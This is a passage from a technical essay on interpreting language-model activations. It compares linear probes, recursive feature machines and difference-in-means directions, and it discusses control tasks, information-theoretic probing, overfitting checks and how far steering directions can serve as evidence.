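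Haufe and colleagues also give a formula that converts a predictor's weights into an "activation pattern". For a single direction, the pattern is proportional to *Cw*, where *C* is the covariance matrix of the channels and *w* is the weight vector. In the two-channel example, *C* has the rows (10, 9) and (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0). For unpenalised linear regression on yes/no labels, the pattern always points in the same direction as the difference in means, so fitting the regression first adds nothing to the interpretation.

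The conversion was tested on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 channels and 1,000 measurements. The weights of unpenalised logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising the squared weights raised the correlation to 0.76, but the converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. The unconverted weights were also consistently large in a corner of the simulated grid that had no signal, so a significance test would not have caught the error.

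A penalty on the squared weights helps because it discourages subtracting the disturbance. In the two-channel example, ridge regression with a penalty λ gives weights proportional to (9 + λ, −9). At λ = 9, the weights point along (2, −1), which has a cosine of 0.89 with (1, 0).

A large ridge can have a similar effect on RFM, because it makes the heights αᵢ nearly proportional to the labels. If the labels also average zero, the bandwidth is wide, and all the distances are about equal, then the first-round gradient is roughly proportional to Σᵢ yᵢaᵢ, which points along the difference in means. This may partly explain why RFM and difference in means steered about equally well on most classes of concepts. If so, the similarity comes from the ridge penalty, not the kernel's nonlinearity.

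The conversion needs some care with a nonlinear predictor. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, applies it to kernel ridge regression by computing the covariance of each input with the prediction. For the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃ from the constructed example, these covariances are (1, 0, 0), so the method would miss x₂ and x₃, just as linear regression does. With RFM, converting each AGOP direction *v* separately into *Cv* is safer. Estimating *C* requires no labels, so researchers could use many more texts, provided those texts resemble the labelled ones.

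### Why a detection direction can still steer

Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two elongated classes of points lying side by side. One direction separates them well, but moving one class onto the other requires a different direction, along which the classes overlap. They call the link between detection and steering a fundamental open question, since in practice their detection vectors often steer successfully.

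The two-channel example suggests a partial answer. Suppose the model's later layers recover *s* as x₁ − x₂ and *d* as x₂. The table shows the effect of a push of length ε.

| Direction of the push | Change in *s* | Change in *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Representing, (1, 0) | ε | 0 |
| Predicting, (1, −1)/√2 | 1.41ε | −0.71ε |

The predicting direction changes the concept more than the representing direction does, but it also changes the disturbance. In the toxicity example, it would make the text more toxic and more formal. The 512-concept steering benchmark scores only whether an answer fits the concept, so it doesn't measure how common such side effects are. Rating the steered texts for unrelated properties, such as formality and length, would help measure this.

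The result depends on how later layers use the activations. If they use only x₁, the predicting direction has an effect of 0.71ε, compared with ε for the representing direction. So if detection and steering agree on one concept, they won't necessarily agree on another.

### What we can read from each method

A logistic probe gives a single weight vector with a definite sign, and its score is a sum of contributions from individual activations. Since each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, we can also split the score exactly into contributions from the earlier layers. A large contribution shows that the probe uses an activation, but as in the two-channel example, that activation may only be cancelling a disturbance.

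RFM's kernel predictor is harder to interpret because it sums a separate term for every training example. Gotsopoulos (2018), writing about brain imaging, notes that researchers typically visualise the weights of linear classifiers but can't do this for kernel models. The AGOP reduces the predictor to a few directions but discards information about how the prediction changes along them, so we can't tell from a top eigenvector whether the concept is present at one end of the direction or at both.

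As noted earlier, an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, and two equal eigenvalues determine only a plane. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small sampling error can turn their eigenvectors a lot. Suppose the true AGOP is diag(4.1, 4) and sampling error adds 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries. The top eigenvector turns by 32 degrees. The same error turns the top eigenvector of diag(4, 1) by only 2 degrees.

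To check whether RFM finds the same thing in two halves of a dataset, researchers should therefore compare the subspaces, not the individual vectors. If the columns of *V* are the top *m* directions, the matrix P = VVᵀ doesn't depend on their signs or on rotations among them. The trace of P₁P₂ divided by *m* is 1 if the two subspaces are identical and averages m/k for random ones, or about 0.0005 for two directions among 4,096 activations.

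Another limitation is that eigenvectors are always perpendicular, while the directions a model uses may not be. If a concept depends in the same way on two directions with a cosine of 0.6, the eigenvectors lie along their sum and difference. Neither eigenvector matches an original direction, although together they span the same plane as the original two.

### When a concept needs several directions

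Despite these problems, the eigenvalues can indicate whether a predictor uses more than one direction, which a logistic probe can't do. If the predictor depends on a single projection, all its gradients lie along one line and the AGOP has only one nonzero eigenvalue, however nonlinear the dependence is. A large second eigenvalue therefore suggests that it uses another direction. Noise also makes the remaining eigenvalues nonzero, so it helps to compare them with those from an RFM trained on shuffled labels.

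Plotting the activations along the two directions, with points coloured by label, can also show a pattern that no single weight vector would reveal. In the simplified Othello case, the points would form four groups, with black discs in two opposite corners and white discs in the other two. Researchers who saw this pattern might have looked for the "mine or yours" labels sooner.

The labels we choose still determine what RFM can find. In the days-of-the-week example, the days are spaced evenly around a circle. Friday projects to 1 on its own direction and the neighbouring days project to 0.62, so a threshold between these values separates Friday from the other six days. A predictor trained only on the label "Friday" could therefore need just one direction. We see the circle only when we train predictors for several days and combine their AGOPs.

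### Control tasks and selectivity

A different problem is that a flexible probe may learn to compute the concept itself when the layer contains only the information needed to compute it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

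Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on the real task may reflect the probe's greater flexibility rather than the way ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe also memorised a great deal, so even linear probes can have considerable capacity.

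Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise their tags.

Selectivity is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for probes. But selectivity assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task. The probe was the least selective in the study, but another test in the study had suggested the opposite. If activations identify words clearly, a probe can use that information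 to solve the control task, so its score partly measures the representation.

### The case for the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the label *T* and the representation *R*, which is how much knowing *R* reduces the uncertainty about *T*. The uncertainty H(T) is the entropy of the labels, and any probe gives a lower bound:

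I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − the probe's expected cross-entropy

A probe with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound. In this framework, restricting the probe can only make the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, because knowing a language includes remembering facts about individual words.

Their argument implies, as they acknowledge, that we would learn nothing from a perfect probe about how the model represents the concept. This is because, if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. In their experiments on English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The activations of BERT, another language model, reduced it to 0.23 bits, but a fixed vector for each word, with no context, already reduced it to 0.39.

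Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may reveal how easy the information is to extract, and call for a more rigorous definition of ease of extraction. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes one based on how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations. A probe that needs many parameters or examples to reach a given accuracy gets a worse score.

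The two sides are largely answering different questions. For a hallucination detector, the right choice is the probe that performs best on new prompts, even if it computes part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the layer. Supporting the claim that the layer stores hallucination as a direction requires a restricted probe, because an unrestricted one could succeed almost regardless of how the layer stores the information.

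A more flexible probe doesn't always change the conclusions. Yang, Jian and colleagues (*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, 2026) gave models written descriptions of someone turning around in a room and probed for the direction the person faced after each turn. In preliminary experiments, using small neural networks as probes raised accuracy, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored higher than LLaMA2-7B, and its accuracy still rose up to layer 20 and fell afterwards.

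Yang and colleagues give no figures for the nonlinear probes, so it isn't clear how large the improvement was. This matters for their other claim, that models struggle to encode the facing direction, because accuracy might no longer be low with a different probe, even though the ranking of models or layers could stay the same.

### Does a linear readout escape the objection?

RFM uses the labels to choose the directions, but with a linear readout the finished detector is a weighted sum of activations, so it can't perform any nonlinear computation on a new prompt. If it works on new prompts, the concept must be at least partly linearly decodable, regardless of how RFM found the weights. With a nonlinear final predictor, Hewitt and Liang's objection applies again.

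The readout can still overfit, however, even though it has few inputs. Suppose we randomly label 200 prompts, 100 per label, and each prompt has 4,096 independent standard normal activations. We then compute the difference in means and project the same prompts onto it. Each prompt contributes to its own class average, which shifts its projection by about 4,096/100 ≈ 41 towards its own label. The other prompts add noise with a standard deviation of about 9. A single projection therefore separates the random labels almost perfectly on these prompts, but on new prompts it predicts the label correctly half the time.

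Fitting the readout on separate validation examples avoids this, but choosing settings on those examples creates a smaller bias. RFM's developers tried 30 settings at each layer, or 960 combinations for a 32-layer model. With random labels and 256 balanced validation examples, the best of 960 independent detectors would be right about 60% of the time. The real combinations are not independent, so their bias would be smaller. The final score still has to come from a third set of examples.

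The following checks would test the whole procedure.

1. Divide the prompts into training, validation and test sets, keeping all prompts about the same person or topic in one set.
2. Train RFM, choose the settings and fit the readout without using the test set.
3. Shuffle the labels within each set and repeat everything from the start, many times. The test AUROC should average about 0.5.
4. Give each person or topic a random label, then train and test on different prompts about the same people or topics.
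5. Run the same checks on a tuned logistic probe.

The labels have to be shuffled before RFM chooses the directions, because shuffling only the readout's labels would miss any leak from the test set into that choice. Step 3 can't measure capacity, because even a very flexible probe scores about 0.5 on new examples with shuffled labels. Step 4 can, since memorised labels help with new prompts about the same topics. If RFM did much better than logistic regression in step 4 but only slightly better on the real concept, its advantage might come from recognising topics.

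Shuffling labels within groups of similar examples can also rule out simple shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on states from different positions in a model's written reasoning, to predict whether transferring a state to another run will succeed. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control at every task and layer in the main results, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For HaluEval, researchers could shuffle labels among answers of similar length to measure how much a detector learns beyond length.

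### The nonlinear representation dilemma

Interventions test whether the model uses a variable, but they have the same problem as probes if the map between activations and variables can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

Suppose a layer stores two variables *r* and *t*, each 1 or −1, and a later layer multiplies them to get the output. The map (r, t) → (rt, t) is one-to-one, so we can also describe the earlier layer as storing the product *rt* and *t*. To test this description, we flip the sign of the product, keep *t* the same and translate back into activations, which flips *r*. The later layer then computes the opposite output, as the description predicts, even though the earlier layer never computed the product.

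*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) generalises this. It proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any neural network to any algorithm, so a successful match is not evidence of how the network works. Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this problem, but only by assuming that the model stores its variables linearly. Pimentel, who had argued for the most powerful probe in 2020, is a co-author.

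Steering with an RFM vector is a restricted edit, because the vector is fixed. As with disc colour in Othello, no fixed vector can flip the product for all four combinations of *r* and *t*. A fixed vector that reliably changes a concept is therefore better evidence for a linear direction than a successful edit through an unrestricted map, though if steering fails, the model may still store the concept in some other form.
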